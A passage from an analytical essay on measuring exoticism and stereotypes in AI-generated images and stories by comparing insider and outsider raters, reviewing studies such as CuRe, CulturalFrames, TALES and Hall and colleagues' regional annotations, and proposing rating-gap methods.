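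Because the prompts named distinctive things, high scores are weak evidence about exoticism. An image generated from the word "sombrero" rightly received the highest possible rating for representativeness. The Mexican cook's hat is a problem because the prompt didn't ask for it, and a survey of named objects can't test whether a model adds such things unprompted.

*CuRe* reports how closely workers agreed when ranking four real photographs by their resemblance to the generated image, but it gives no similar figure for representativeness or stereotypes. Agreement on the ranking task was about 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and random rankings would average 0.5.

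### What the questions asked

The three questionnaires look similar but cover different ground:

| Study | Typicality or fit | Stereotypes | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiden and colleagues | "Does it reflect real life / true characteristics?" (five answers, from yes to no) | "Are there any stereotypes?" (yes or no, and which) | "Are there any demeaning connotations?" (yes or no, and which) |
| *CulturalFrames* | Does the image match the prompt, including cultural details that the prompt implies? (0, 0.5 or 1) | Does it show a stereotype, defined as a narrow, over-generalised or inaccurate view? (yes or no) | No question |
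| *CuRe* | "How likely can the item in this image be found in your country?" (1 to 5) | How much does it reflect stereotypes about your culture or country? (1 to 5) | Does it seem offensive or harmful? (1 to 5) |

None of these questions is about exaggeration. Raters still complained about it in the comments, and they scored it under whatever heading was available.

A prompt in *CulturalFrames* asked for two German friends hugging in a café, and the model added beer to the image. Two Germans objected that people don't usually drink beer in a café. Beer is a familiar symbol of Germany, shown here on the wrong occasion, like the sombrero in the kitchen. But *CulturalFrames* lists the complaint as a reason for a lower prompt-match score, along with the remark that the hug was hard to see.

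In *CuRe*, one Iranian rated an image of the Golestan Palace 2 out of 5 for representativeness, citing an irrelevant floor pattern, which is an error, and "exaggerated" walls. Another Iranian gave the same image 5. A picture of the São Paulo carnival scored 1 out of 5, with feedback that it was stereotypically extravagant and got people's appearance wrong. The scores alone don't show how many points each image lost for exaggeration and how many for errors.

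The typicality question in *CuRe* is also ambiguous. The question's introduction asked whether the image showed the object as it would typically appear in the rater's country, but the line that workers scored asked only whether the item could be found there. When asked for the Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, the model produced an image of mountains and fjords. One Norwegian rated it 1 because it showed no clothing. Another also noted that it was not a costume, but rated it 5 as a beautiful landscape associated with Norwegian heritage. *CuRe* treats such answers as a mismatch between the workers' opinions and their scores, but 5 is a good answer to the line they scored, because fjords can be found in Norway.

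Insiders can also rate an image highly because it shows a national emblem, as with the fjord. A model that replaced every Norwegian subject with scenery would get high ratings from people like the second Norwegian, although it would show foreigners only a tourist's view of Norway.

### Giving raters examples of stereotypes

A pilot of the *CuRe* survey revealed a "vast gulf" in how workers understood "stereotypical", so *CuRe* added examples before the question. These included criminals drawn as Black men, Palestinians drawn as militants, chief executives drawn as white men, and the African slums and exotic or sexualised Chinese people mentioned earlier. The survey gave no examples for offensiveness.

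Examples probably make raters' answers more alike, because everyone starts from the same pictures, but they don't necessarily bring the answers closer to what insiders would have said unprompted. If a Polish rater thinks of a stereotype as any cliché, but the examples are mostly insulting or discriminatory, she may adopt the researchers' meaning and give a harmless cliché a 1. If the other two raters do the same, the improved agreement partly measures how well all three followed the instructions.

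The choice of examples matters too, because all of them depict people or cities, whereas many of the survey's objects are dumplings, bridges, hats or pots. Someone looking at a bowl of noodles has no comparable example and may conclude that noodles cannot be stereotyped. The instructions also said that the researchers wanted to know whether images were "more stereotypical than accurate", which encourages workers to excuse a cliché if it is accurate. Both effects would lower the ratings, and the averages were low, but *CuRe* does not compare workers who saw the examples with those who did not. Showing the examples to a randomly chosen half of the workers would have made it possible to measure their effect.

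Another remedy is to ask separately whether a stereotype exists and whether an image shows it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* used twelve student raters, who did not have to belong to any culture in the pictures. For each of 100 cases, they said whether a stated generalisation was "a real societal stereotype" and separately scored how strongly three images showed it. A rater can then agree that foreigners associate Mexicans with sombreros but say that a particular picture contains none.

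To measure exoticism, these studies would also need to ask about degree. A rater could say whether the clothing is plainer than people would wear on that occasion, about right, or more elaborate, and report errors and insults separately. The Pakistani complaint about theatrical shalwar kameez would then fall under "more elaborate" without implying that the garment was wrong or offensive. A few automatic measures already make this distinction. *Culture in Action* (Malakouti, Gong and Kovashka, 2025), for example, scores exaggeration separately from incorrect details.

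Asking insiders how they feel about a picture is no substitute for asking whether it is stereotypical. Kiden and colleagues found that neither satisfaction nor emotional reactions closely followed judgements about stereotypes. The Irish evaluators gave fairly positive emotional ratings to family pictures full of alcohol because relatives gazing at pints of Guinness made them laugh, but one of them complained in the discussion that "everybody must think the Irish absolutely do nothing but drink". In *CulturalFrames*, the overall score had a correlation of only −0.21 with finding a stereotype, compared with 0.68 for a good match with the prompt.

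### Which insiders notice what

Averages can hide the judgments of the people with the most relevant knowledge. The Swiss coherence scores for the Bavarian lederhosen average a respectable 3.3, even though the German-speaking rater noticed that the picture showed the wrong country. A majority vote would also have approved the image. When one insider disagrees and gives a reason that others can check, it makes sense to check it before averaging the scores.

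The Guinness pictures raise a different problem. Irish participants living abroad minded them more than residents did, although both groups saw the same glasses. Facts about Irish drinking would not settle whose reaction should count, so a study should report the two groups separately. *CulturalFrames* mostly excluded emigrants, so it could not have found this difference.

Age and gender also made some difference in *CulturalFrames*, at least to how well raters thought the images matched the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters aged 18 to 24 gave an average of 0.75 and those aged 45 or over gave 0.68, while randomly divided groups of raters differed by only about 0.01. The researchers suggest that older people may be more deeply anchored in the culture, but the older raters may equally have been less used to generated pictures and their oddities. In South Korea, by contrast, it was the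 youngest of Kiden and colleagues' raters who objected to the double eyelids, though this was a single person answering a different question.

Men's and women's scores differed by only 0.02 overall, but the gaps were larger and ran in opposite directions in Chile, where women gave 0.80 and men 0.68, and China, where men gave 0.70 and women 0.60. These national figures call for caution. The study had 35 Chilean raters with an average age of 31, so the score of 0.45 from Chileans aged 45 or over must rest on very few people. The comparisons show that a panel's make-up can affect its scores, but none of them concerns stereotypes, so they don't show which insiders are most alert to exoticism.

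### What a low insider rating leaves open

Suppose Nigerian raters give two pictures of a Lagos office 2 out of 5 each for typicality. One shows everyone in ceremonial robes, and the other shows desks melting into the floor. Foreigners might give the robes picture 4, because it matches their idea of Nigeria, and the melting desks 2, because desks don't melt in any country. Only the robes picture has a gap between insider and outsider ratings, and a study that asked only Nigerians would miss it. The Nigerians' comments would reveal that the robes were the problem, but not that foreigners found them convincing, let alone enjoyed them.

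Some insiders have theories about how outsiders see their culture. Mexican evaluators in Kiden and colleagues' study traced colourful party decorations to *Coco*, the 2017 Pixar film about the Day of the Dead. South Koreans said their images looked more like Korean television drama than Korean life. Both explanations are plausible. If the second is right, the fantasy is partly a Korean export and possibly a case of self-exoticism. But a picture's resemblance to a film that foreigners like is only indirect evidence that foreigners would find the picture typical or appealing.

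Evaluators' predictions about how foreigners would react sometimes point away from exoticism. One Ugandan evaluator feared that foreigners who saw the images of her country "will not be attracted to visit", while Swiss evaluators thought the clichés in theirs might attract tourists. Nobody asked any foreigners, so these predictions are untested. If both were right, the Ugandan images offended insiders without giving outsiders the mild, pleasant strangeness that Staszak describes, while the Swiss images gave outsiders a fantasy without offending anyone. A study that measured exoticism by insiders' displeasure would then have ranked the two countries in the wrong order.

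Without outsiders, it is also hard to compare countries. Raters in *CulturalFrames* flagged stereotypes most often in images of Japan and Iran. However, raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including image quality, which should depend less on culture. The models may have drawn Asian countries worse in every respect, or the raters there may have been stricter. To find out, Japanese and Polish raters could score the images of each other's countries. If the Japanese raters were strict, they would give low scores to the Polish images too, and a researcher could adjust for this before measuring the gap between insiders and outsiders.

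## Image studies that compare insiders with outsiders

Most researchers who collect ratings of generated images recruit only insiders. In a 2024 study that comes close to a trial run of the proposed test, Hall and colleagues asked people inside and outside a region to judge the same pictures of it. Their annotators lived in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, and the pictures showed all three regions, so everyone was an insider for one region and an outsider for the other two.

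### Six objects in three regions

The pictures showed bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some were real photographs from GeoDE, a collection of photographs that people took of everyday objects in the regions where they lived. Two paid image generators made the rest from prompts such as "car in Africa" or just "car". Based on the paper's citations, the generators appear to have been DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.1.

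Hall and colleagues collected over 65,000 annotations, but only about 30% concern regions. Most came from a task in which annotators compared two pictures with a third, saying which was more similar to it and which was more appealing. In the regional task, one person from each region judged each of 6,600 single pictures, which makes 19,800 annotations. The researchers discarded about 2% of these because the annotators had too often failed to recognise objects in real photographs.

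In the regional task, an annotator first said whether the picture showed the object. If it did, she selected every region she thought had similar objects, then did the same for the background. This standard is easier to meet than typicality, because a Nigerian who sees a clay cooking pot once a year could still accept it as African.

Insiders accepted real photographs of their region more often than outsiders did, for both objects and backgrounds. The results for generated pictures were mixed. Hall and colleagues plot the acceptance rates without giving the numbers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

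In their examples of disagreement, insiders were more willing to accept plain things, such as a real bag without a regional pattern or a generated car on a nondescript street. Outsiders were more willing to accept simple cooking pots as Southeast Asian, and rural scenes with crude infrastructure as African or Southeast Asian. They were also more willing to accept saucy pasta and plates of meat and potatoes as European.

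The two groups may have approached the question differently. An insider can ask whether people near her own such a bag, while an outsider has to look for something that points to Africa, which a plain bag lacks. Some of the 23 annotators who answered a survey after the tasks described looking for such signs. One in Southeast Asia expected a European place to be "classy or elegant", and one in Europe recognised Africa by houses that "were not developed".

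Another annotator sometimes searched Google for pictures of Africa before answering. Image models learn from captioned web pictures, so this annotator may have checked the model's images of Africa against pictures much like the ones it learned from.

### Continents, pots and busy annotators

The African annotators lived in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. An annotator in Cairo who rejected a picture of a village may have recognised a caricature, or she may not have known what a Nigerian village looks like. The prompts made such rejections harder to interpret because they named a continent. Streets differ across Africa, so neither the generator nor the annotator had a specific place as a reference.

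Each picture had only one annotator per region, so a disagreement about a single picture may just reflect a difference between two people. Averaging over thousands of pictures helps, but only 20 annotators in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia remained after the quality checks. Some completed fewer than ten jobs and others hundreds, so a few very active annotators could have strongly influenced a region's results.

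The question about the object may also have removed some of the insiders' strongest objections. Southeast Asian annotators said that some generated storefronts were not storefronts, while outsiders thought they were. An insider who answered no to this question was not asked which region the picture resembled.

The generators are old. Annotators in all three regions found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 was the most likely to produce a picture with a regional look and the least likely to include the requested object. For example, a request for a cooking pot in Africa could return a scene that looked African but had no pot in it. Newer models rarely fail so badly. People might also have reacted differently to pictures of people than to pictures of objects, since costume provokes many of the complaints about exoticism.

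Hall and colleagues also grouped the outsiders together. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, participants in the Mexican, Swiss and Irish groups blamed an "Americanisation" of their cultures for some of the stereotypes they saw. Checking this explanation would require American outsiders, and Hall and colleagues had none.

### Why the automatic region score favoured stereotypes

Hall and colleagues also tested an automated substitute for annotators, using CLIP to measure how similar a picture was to the name of a region. Generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia, which tended to be strongly stereotyped, scored up to 2 to 5 points higher than generated pictures of Europe or real photographs.

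CLIP's training on captioned pictures probably explains this, since people are more likely to write "Africa" under a photograph of a thatched village than under one of a parked car. A picture full of thatch therefore resembles more of the training pictures captioned with that word. The score measures how strongly a picture signals "Africa", much as an outsider would judge it, and barely reflects whether Africans would find the scene ordinary. A developer who chose the model with the highest score could be choosing the one that puts the most thatch in its pictures.

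Malakouti and colleagues give an example from Indonesia, where children play a version of rock-paper-scissors called elephant, ant, man. A picture that contained actual elephants got a higher CLIP score than a more faithful one. Across their study, such scores tended to rise with exaggeration, although people considered exaggerated pictures less faithful.

### Four combinations of acceptance

Suppose insiders and outsiders each accept or reject a picture as typical of a place. Each of the four possible results has an obvious explanation and at least one alternative.

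| Insiders | Outsiders | Obvious reading | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | The picture is faithful | Insiders have adopted the exotic image, or the question is too easy |
| Reject | Accept | The picture is exotic | Outsiders missed an error, or insiders dislike or don't know something real |
| Accept | Reject | Outsiders don't know ordinary life there | Outsiders expected something more exotic |
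| Reject | Reject | The picture is broken or plainly wrong | The exaggeration is so crude that everyone sees it |

Errors that outsiders fail to notice are the most serious problem for the test, because they can occur without any fantasy and are probably common. They can also have a large effect. If the French-speaking Swiss who missed the Bavarian lederhosen count as outsiders to southern German dress, their average coherence score differs from the German-speaking insider's by 3.5 points on a five-point scale.

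Insiders can also reject an accurate picture. A person in Kampala might refuse to call a picture of a slum typical because she is tired of seeing her city shown that way, or because she lives in another part of it. If foreigners accept the picture, the difference in ratings looks like exoticism even though thousands of people live in such streets. It would help to ask separately whether the scene exists and whether it is typical.

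When outsiders reject a picture that insiders accept, they may be revealing their own fantasy of the culture. Foreigners might say that a photograph of an accountant at her desk in Lagos doesn't look Nigerian, either because they don't know that Lagos has offices like that or because they expect a Nigerian picture to have robes in it. Hall and colleagues' plain bags have the same ambiguity. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show the outsiders a second photograph that differs only in the accountant's clothes. If they accept the same office when she wears a robe, they rejected the first photograph because it didn't have one.

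The test can miss exoticism when insiders and outsiders both reject a picture, as they might with the sarees drawn in place of suits. A developer who looked only for disagreement between the groups would miss the crudest images, which insiders' ratings alone would have caught.

### Measuring the gap and subtracting the photographs

Ratings on a scale contain more information than yes-or-no answers, because a researcher can subtract the insiders' average from the outsiders' to get the rating gap. Suppose Mexican and foreign raters see 20 generated pictures and 20 real photographs of Mexican kitchens, and rate how typical each is of a kitchen in Mexico, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). All the numbers in this example are invented.

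| Pictures | Outsiders | Insiders | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 3.9 | 2.4 | +1.5 |
| Real photographs | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.8 |

The foreigners marked the real kitchens down, presumably because they had not seen many. They were no more familiar with Mexican kitchens when they looked at the generated pictures, but they still rated those 1.5 points higher than the Mexicans did. Subtracting the gap on the photographs allows for their unfamiliarity:

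adjusted gap = 1.5 − (−0.8) = 2.3

Comparing each group's ratings of the two sets gives the same number. The foreigners rated the generated pictures 0.3 points higher than the real photographs, and the Mexicans rated them 2.0 points lower, a difference of 2.3 points.

If the foreigners had just been generous raters, they would have rated the real kitchens too highly as well. With a gap of +1.5 on both sets, the adjusted gap would be zero, and the researcher would have no reason to attribute the foreigners' higher ratings to the generator.

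The subtraction assumes that unfamiliarity lowers outsiders' ratings equally for photographs and generated pictures, which may be false. Real kitchens might contain a local stove that foreigners don't recognise, while the generator draws a generic one. Foreigners would then have a reason to mark down only the photographs, and the adjusted gap would be too large. The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of errors that appear only in the generated pictures. If Mexicans notice a Salvadoran dish on the table and foreigners don't, the adjusted gap still includes the resulting difference in ratings.

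The choice of photographs also matters, because pictures from a travel website may themselves be exoticized, for example by featuring sombreros. Subtracting the gap between insider and outsider ratings of such pictures would remove part of the exoticism the researcher wanted to find. GeoDE is a suitable source because residents photographed ordinary objects around them. Malakouti and colleagues found their reference photographs through Google, but they searched in the local language as well as in English, which probably reduces the problem.

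### Two newer studies with real photographs

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Jury Duty* why a study needs photographs. They recruited five American and five mainland Chinese raters, aged 24 to 30, who were familiar with both cultures. To count as an insider, a rater had to identify with the group culturally and ethnically, speak its language and spend at least ten hours a week on its social media. Residence was not a criterion. The raters judged 626 pictures of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture, all made with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. Each picture came with an opinion question, such as how good the food looked.

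The American and Chinese raters agreed about which culture each picture showed but rated the pictures differently. Their ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. Raters within each group agreed well with one another, with an alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, so the difference between the groups wasn't just noise.

Most of the disagreement was evidently about the subjects rather than how Gemini depicted them. When Lee and colleagues repeated the exercise with 60 real photographs, the groups still differed by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 1.72 for the matching generated pictures. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with poor quality, while people in China see convenience stores as a source of fresh meals, so they would disagree about a photograph of the food too.

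In this study, the Americans rated American pictures 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones on average, and the Chinese rated Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher than American ones. These figures imply that outsiders' ratings were about 1.5 points lower than insiders', averaged over the two cultures. This negative rating gap is the opposite of what exoticism should produce.

This is hardly evidence against exoticism, though. Lee and colleagues chose subjects on which the groups were likely to disagree, and left out pictures full of stereotypical symbols, such as one of a man with an American flag, a bald eagle and a red pickup truck. They also asked raters whether they approved of the pictures, and a rater can find a meal unappetising but still typical.

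In *CAIRe*, Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025) collected almost all the data needed for the subtraction. They generated 200 pictures of things most cultures have, such as breakfasts and weddings, in ten countries, and found a matching web picture for each. Twenty people from across the ten countries rated each picture, but they rated its relevance to their own country. A German who saw a wedding in India rated its relevance to Germany, which is little evidence of whether she found it typically Indian.

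That question suited the researchers' purpose of checking an automatic measure of cultural relevance. If they had asked every rater about the country in the prompt, the same pictures and raters would have given ten comparisons of insiders with outsiders, although with about two insiders per picture.

### "Wrong" or "overdone"

Even with good photographs, a single typicality rating cannot distinguish ignorance from fantasy. Suppose Mexican raters give 2 out of 5 to both the cook in the sombrero and a cook serving pupusas as a Mexican speciality, while foreigners give both pictures 4. The rating gap is 2 for each picture, even though the Mexicans object to the pupusas because they are Salvadoran and to the sombrero because nobody wears one to cook.

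Also asking raters whether anything in the picture is wrong for Mexico, and whether anything is overdone, would separate the cases. The pupusas should score high on the first question and the sombrero on the second. The questions should be separate because a picture can have both problems, as when the cook in the sombrero serves pupusas.

Malakouti and colleagues came close to this design, but they had no outsiders and only two people filled in each form. Their raters were nationals of 11 countries, and each rated pictures of their own country. They scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how well it showed an activity there, how exaggerated it was and how incorrect it was, and they had to describe the errors in writing.

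Outsiders should also answer the question about exaggeration. If they say the sombrero is not overdone, they probably believe that Mexicans cook in sombreros. If they say it is overdone but still prefer the picture, they enjoy it despite knowing that it exaggerates.

A high score for exaggeration could also reflect the model's general style. Some image models make everything too bright and too pretty, including Swiss villages and American diners. Before calling a Mexican market exotic because its colours are exaggerated, a researcher should ask American insiders how exaggerated the colours are in the model's American markets. Only the exaggeration beyond that level would be specific to Mexico.

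Raters who see one picture at a time, as in Hall and colleagues' regional task, cannot notice repetition across pictures, even if they are asked about exaggeration.

### When insiders accept the exotic image

Self-exoticism would shrink the rating gap without changing the pictures. In the invented kitchen example, suppose half of the Mexican raters are fond of the sombrero as a national symbol and give the generated pictures 3.9, as the foreigners do. The other half still give them 2.4. The Mexican average rises to 3.15 and the gap falls from 1.5 to 0.75. A researcher who tested one model with the original panel and another with this one might wrongly conclude that the second model was half as exotic.

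In this case, the individual ratings would show the problem, because they would form two clusters with few Mexicans near the average. If nearly all the insiders liked the sombrero, the ratings would form only one cluster, and the picture would look faithful.

A small gap between insider and outsider ratings is not evidence of self-exoticism either, since an accurate picture would also produce one. To distinguish self-exoticism from accuracy, the researcher needs information that doesn't depend on anybody's idea of the nation. For example, she could count the cooks wearing sombreros in photographs of a hundred ordinary Mexican kitchens. If there are none, but Mexican raters call generated pictures of cooks in sombreros typical, the raters are probably describing a symbol of Mexico rather than its kitchens.

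### Which pictures outsiders like and choose

Typicality ratings measure belief, but the art-historical account of exoticism also concerns desire. Diaz and Stöckl (2025) studied something closer to desire in *Cultural Differences in Perception and Engagement of AI-Generated Online Ads*. They showed 75 Colombians and 41 Austrians Instagram ads with text by GPT-4 and pictures by DALL-E 3. Two of the ads were for skiing and a hotel in the Alps, so the Austrians were the insiders for those two.

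The Colombians rated the Alpine ads higher than the Austrians did for visual appeal (an average of 3.25 out of 5, compared with 1.87) and overall quality (3.28, compared with 2.53), but ratings of credibility did not differ significantly. The Colombians apparently found the Alps more attractive without finding the ads much more believable, which is roughly how one would expect people to respond to an exotic picture. This is also a case of Latin Americans finding Europe exotic, whereas Staszak thinks that exoticism in the full sense has so far been Western.

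The result could have explanations other than exotic appeal. The Colombians found the whole collection of ads more visually appealing, so some of the difference may come from how they used the scale, though the groups' ratings of overall quality differed significantly only for the Alpine ads. The Austrians were also better at telling generated ads from real ones (they scored 0.757 and the Colombians 0.657, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so they may have disliked the ads for looking artificial. Diaz and Stöckl suggest that the Colombians were curious, hoped to visit such places or lacked the knowledge to be critical. Adding ads for Colombian coffee farms would help test whether exotic appeal explains the result. If it does, the Austrians should rate those ads higher than the Colombians do.

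Hall and colleagues' annotators also chose the more appealing of two pictures. Some chose a generated car for its stereotyped background, but annotators generally preferred new, clean and colourful things to dirty or rusty ones. So outsiders may not have liked the crude, rural scenes they accepted as African. If exoticism requires a pleasant kind of strangeness, their acceptance of those scenes is better evidence that they stereotyped Africa than that they exoticised it.

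Larger experiments have examined how people choose among AI-generated pictures. For *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2025), Gao, Xia and Zhong collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and the design service Canva, and ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults in 2024 and 2025. The experiments dealt with stereotypes about sex and race, so the results apply to foreign cultures only by analogy.

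Gao and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose a stereotyped picture when more of the available pictures were stereotyped, and that people's existing biases also affected their choices. Frequent stereotyped choices may therefore reflect availability rather than desire. If three of the four pictures that a generator offers contain sombreros, someone who picks at random will choose a picture with a sombrero 75% of the time. A researcher who wants to know whether foreigners prefer pictures with sombreros should offer equal numbers with and without them.

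People who were told about the stereotypes corrected their choices only when they considered the stereotype harmful. Many foreigners would probably consider the sombrero harmless. If the finding applies here, a label warning that a picture exaggerates Mexican dress would do little to stop people from using it.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, studied gender bias by having 1,881 people use a simulated image generator whose output the researchers controlled. Most participants preferred pictures that matched the actual shares of men and women in society, or that were more balanced. But a preference for accuracy helps only people who know what is accurate. An American who has met plenty of male and female doctors can judge whether pictures of doctors are accurate. If he has never been to Mexico and believes that most men there wear sombreros,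 he may choose a picture of a man in a sombrero because he wants to be accurate.

A researcher could separate that belief from a taste for the exotic by varying the purpose of the picture. One group of foreigners would choose a picture of Mexican office workers for a news article about wages, and another group would choose one for a holiday brochure. If foreigners think the sombrero is accurate, both groups should choose pictures that include it, but if they merely enjoy it, the brochure group should tend to choose it more often.

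## Comparisons of insiders and outsiders on text

Language models also put traditional dress and arts into everyday scenes where they don't belong. For *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked people in India to read model-written stories set in places they knew. In a story set in Rajasthan, the pupils went to school in "angrakhi and lehenga", which one reader said people wear for festivals. In a story set in Kerala, the main character belonged to the school's Kathakali group, although Kathakali is a dance form too specialised for a casual school performance.

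### Festivals, spices and needless explanations

Exotic prose fills an ordinary day with festivals, spices and traditional dress. According to *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on story generation, model-written stories about non-Western children focus disproportionately on cultural heritage and family. The local detail may be superficial. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), word counts by Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues suggest that 9–17% of the vocabulary accounts for the differences between children's stories for 193 nationalities.

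Prose can also explain things, unlike a picture without a caption. In one of Bhagat and colleagues' stories, a man called Rajeev wakes to the smell of filter coffee, "a staple in every South Indian household". A reader objected that many South Indians prefer tea. Even if the claim about coffee were true, South Indian readers would not need to be told it, just as British readers would not need to be told that tea is a hot drink popular in Britain.

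Whether an explanation is out of place depends on the reader. A story about a wedding in Odisha, in eastern India, explained dalma as "lentil curry with vegetables", which readers in Odisha wouldn't need but readers in Punjab might. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool developed with professional writers, one expert noted that a writer of South Asian origin may have in mind readers of English in South Asia, America or Europe, who expect different styles. Researchers should therefore tell raters whom a story is for before asking whether it explains too much.

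The narrator's questions can also sound like an outsider's. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) had five language models write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries, without giving the reporter a nationality. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against two human annotators, classified each reporter as sounding like an insider or an outsider. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the American interviews, 42% of the Chinese ones and 73% of those from Papua New Guinea. The most distinctive words included "inclusion" and "individualism" for the United States, "lantern" and "piety" for China, and "tribes" and "ceremonial" for Papua New Guinea. Words such as "lantern" and "ceremonial" are better evidence of exoticism than an outsider's tone, because a foreign reporter can also ask about ordinary things such as bus fares.

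### Why raters need the whole passage

Asking insiders whether each separate claim in a story is true would catch many errors, but it would miss problems in how details are combined or repeated. It would catch the wedding guest in one story who wore a mundavalya, an ornament that only the bride and groom wear in Maharashtra. It would miss a meal in Amritsar that combined rajma chawal (beans with rice) with sarson ka saag (mustard greens) and roti. A reader said that these dishes are all strongly associated with the region, but that people don't usually eat them together. It would also miss the repetition in a story that another reader said had "a very high focus on Jasmine", since a single mention of jasmine would have been unremarkable.

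Checking sentences for generalisations can also miss stereotypes that a story conveys through its characters. Annotators for *Not What, But How* (2026), a study of how chatbots talk about cultures, looked for group names, generalising grammar and claims that a group has lasting traits. They would catch "Nepalis are mountaineers", but a story in which every Nepali character climbs mountains may contain no such sentence.

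Bhagat and colleagues found further evidence that testing single facts is not enough. They turned their readers' objections into 1,683 standalone questions, such as where in Manipur a particular statue stands. On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly, and they did about as well on questions drawn from mistakes in their own stories. Their accuracy was about 60% in Indian languages. The models therefore often made mistakes in stories about facts they could give correctly when asked directly.

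Clichés were especially hard to turn into questions. In one question, the model had to choose which of two sentences about kolam, the patterns that South Indians draw on the floor, was a cliché. A model that chooses correctly may still overuse kolam when it writes a story.

Bhagat and colleagues asked readers to mark faulty phrases as well as rate how relatable each story was, because a rating alone doesn't show what the reader disliked. The number of faults correlated only weakly with the rating (−0.27), so readers often related to a story despite its faults, or didn't relate to one that had few.

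### Indian readers of 540 stories

To decide which faults to look for, the team first showed GPT-4 stories to 24 people at an Indian academic institution. One participant said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India". The participants' objections fell into seven categories, including cultural inaccuracies, unlikely scenarios and clichés, which covered stereotypes, exaggeration and romanticised tropes.

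For the main study, the researchers hired 108 people from 71 cities, towns and villages. All lived in their region and were native speakers of its language. After an hour of training in the categories, each read five stories set in a place they knew well, some in English and some in their own language. Six models wrote the stories, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

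Readers found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the 540 stories and an average of 5.4 per story. These figures cover more than exoticism, because the categories also included bad grammar, misspelt names and faulty logic. Language errors were the main problem in the Indian-language stories. In the English stories, the most common fault was cultural inaccuracy, with an average of 0.8 per story, so clichés averaged no more than that.

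Some of the prompts also invited an outsider's view. One asked for a story in which a tourist visits a family and learns from "unfamiliar traditions". This prompt calls for local colour, as does a request for a picture of a "traditional celebration". A prompt about something ordinary, such as an afternoon at the office, would be a better test for exoticism because it would not call for local colour.

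Each reader's stories were tailored to that reader's place, so the study doesn't show whether a neighbour would have raised the same objections. It does show why place matters, since stories set in towns and villages with fewer than 100,000 people typically had one more fault than stories set in cities of over a million. A reader from Mumbai might have missed some of the faults in the small-town stories, although any study that defines insiders by nationality would count her as an insider.

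Counting faults can also favour bland writing. A story with no details of food or clothing can't make them seem exotic, but nobody would recognise the town it depicts. Stories by Meta's Llama 3.3 had the fewest faults (3.5 per story) but also the fewest culturally specific details, about 46 per story compared with 87 for Gemini. Gemini's stories had slightly more faults (3.9) but were rated much more relatable, averaging 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

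Asking raters about "cultural relevance" instead could reward exoticism. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), pairs of annotators rated the cultural relevance of generated stories for Indonesia, China and Egypt. Their scores had a correlation of 0.9 in every case except the English stories for Indonesia, where it was 0.4. People can evidently agree about relevance, but they might rate a story as more relevant each time the model adds a stock cultural detail such as a lantern.

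### Indian writers with AI suggestions

Insiders can also end up writing exotic prose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a site for paid studies. All had always lived in their own country. They wrote three short English essays, on a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. A randomly chosen group in each country saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them by pressing tab.

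The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average embedding similarity between texts from the two countries on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program trained to tell Indian from American texts correctly classified 90.6% of those written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

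The researchers also compared Indian essays on the same subject by hand. Writing about biryani without AI suggestions, one person described the Malabar style of cooking it and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote of "rich flavors and spices" and "aromatic" rice. Agarwal and colleagues consider such words a subtle exoticising of Indian food. Similarly, essays on Diwali, the festival of lights, written with suggestions left out the worship of the goddess Laxmi and mentioned "joyous celebrations" instead.

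The loss of detail is clear in these examples, but the exoticism is less certain. American restaurants also describe pizza as rich and flavourful. The researchers examined only the Indian essays in this way, so GPT-4o may have suggested the same adjectives to Americans writing about their own food. At least one Indian writer also described Indian cooking as exotic without AI, referring to "exotic ingredients like nutmeg" in an essay on biryani.

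Other suggestions were Western. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared as a favourite in three of the Indian essays written with suggestions and in none written without them, though the numbers are too small to prove an effect. As with the East Asian portraits whose faces looked too Western, insiders may have to object to both exotic details and the absence of local ones in the same text.

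Accepting a phrase is also weak evidence that an insider approves of it. AI suggestions supplied about half of the text in the Indian participants' essays, but the participants were paid $2 and finished faster with help. A participant who accepted a suggestion after the word "rich" when describing biryani may have adopted a foreigner's view of the dish or may just have wanted to reach the 50-word minimum. Agarwal and colleagues could have investigated this by showing the finished essays to other Indians and to Americans without saying which ones had AI help, but they relied on their own reading instead.

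### Which stereotypes people know at home and abroad

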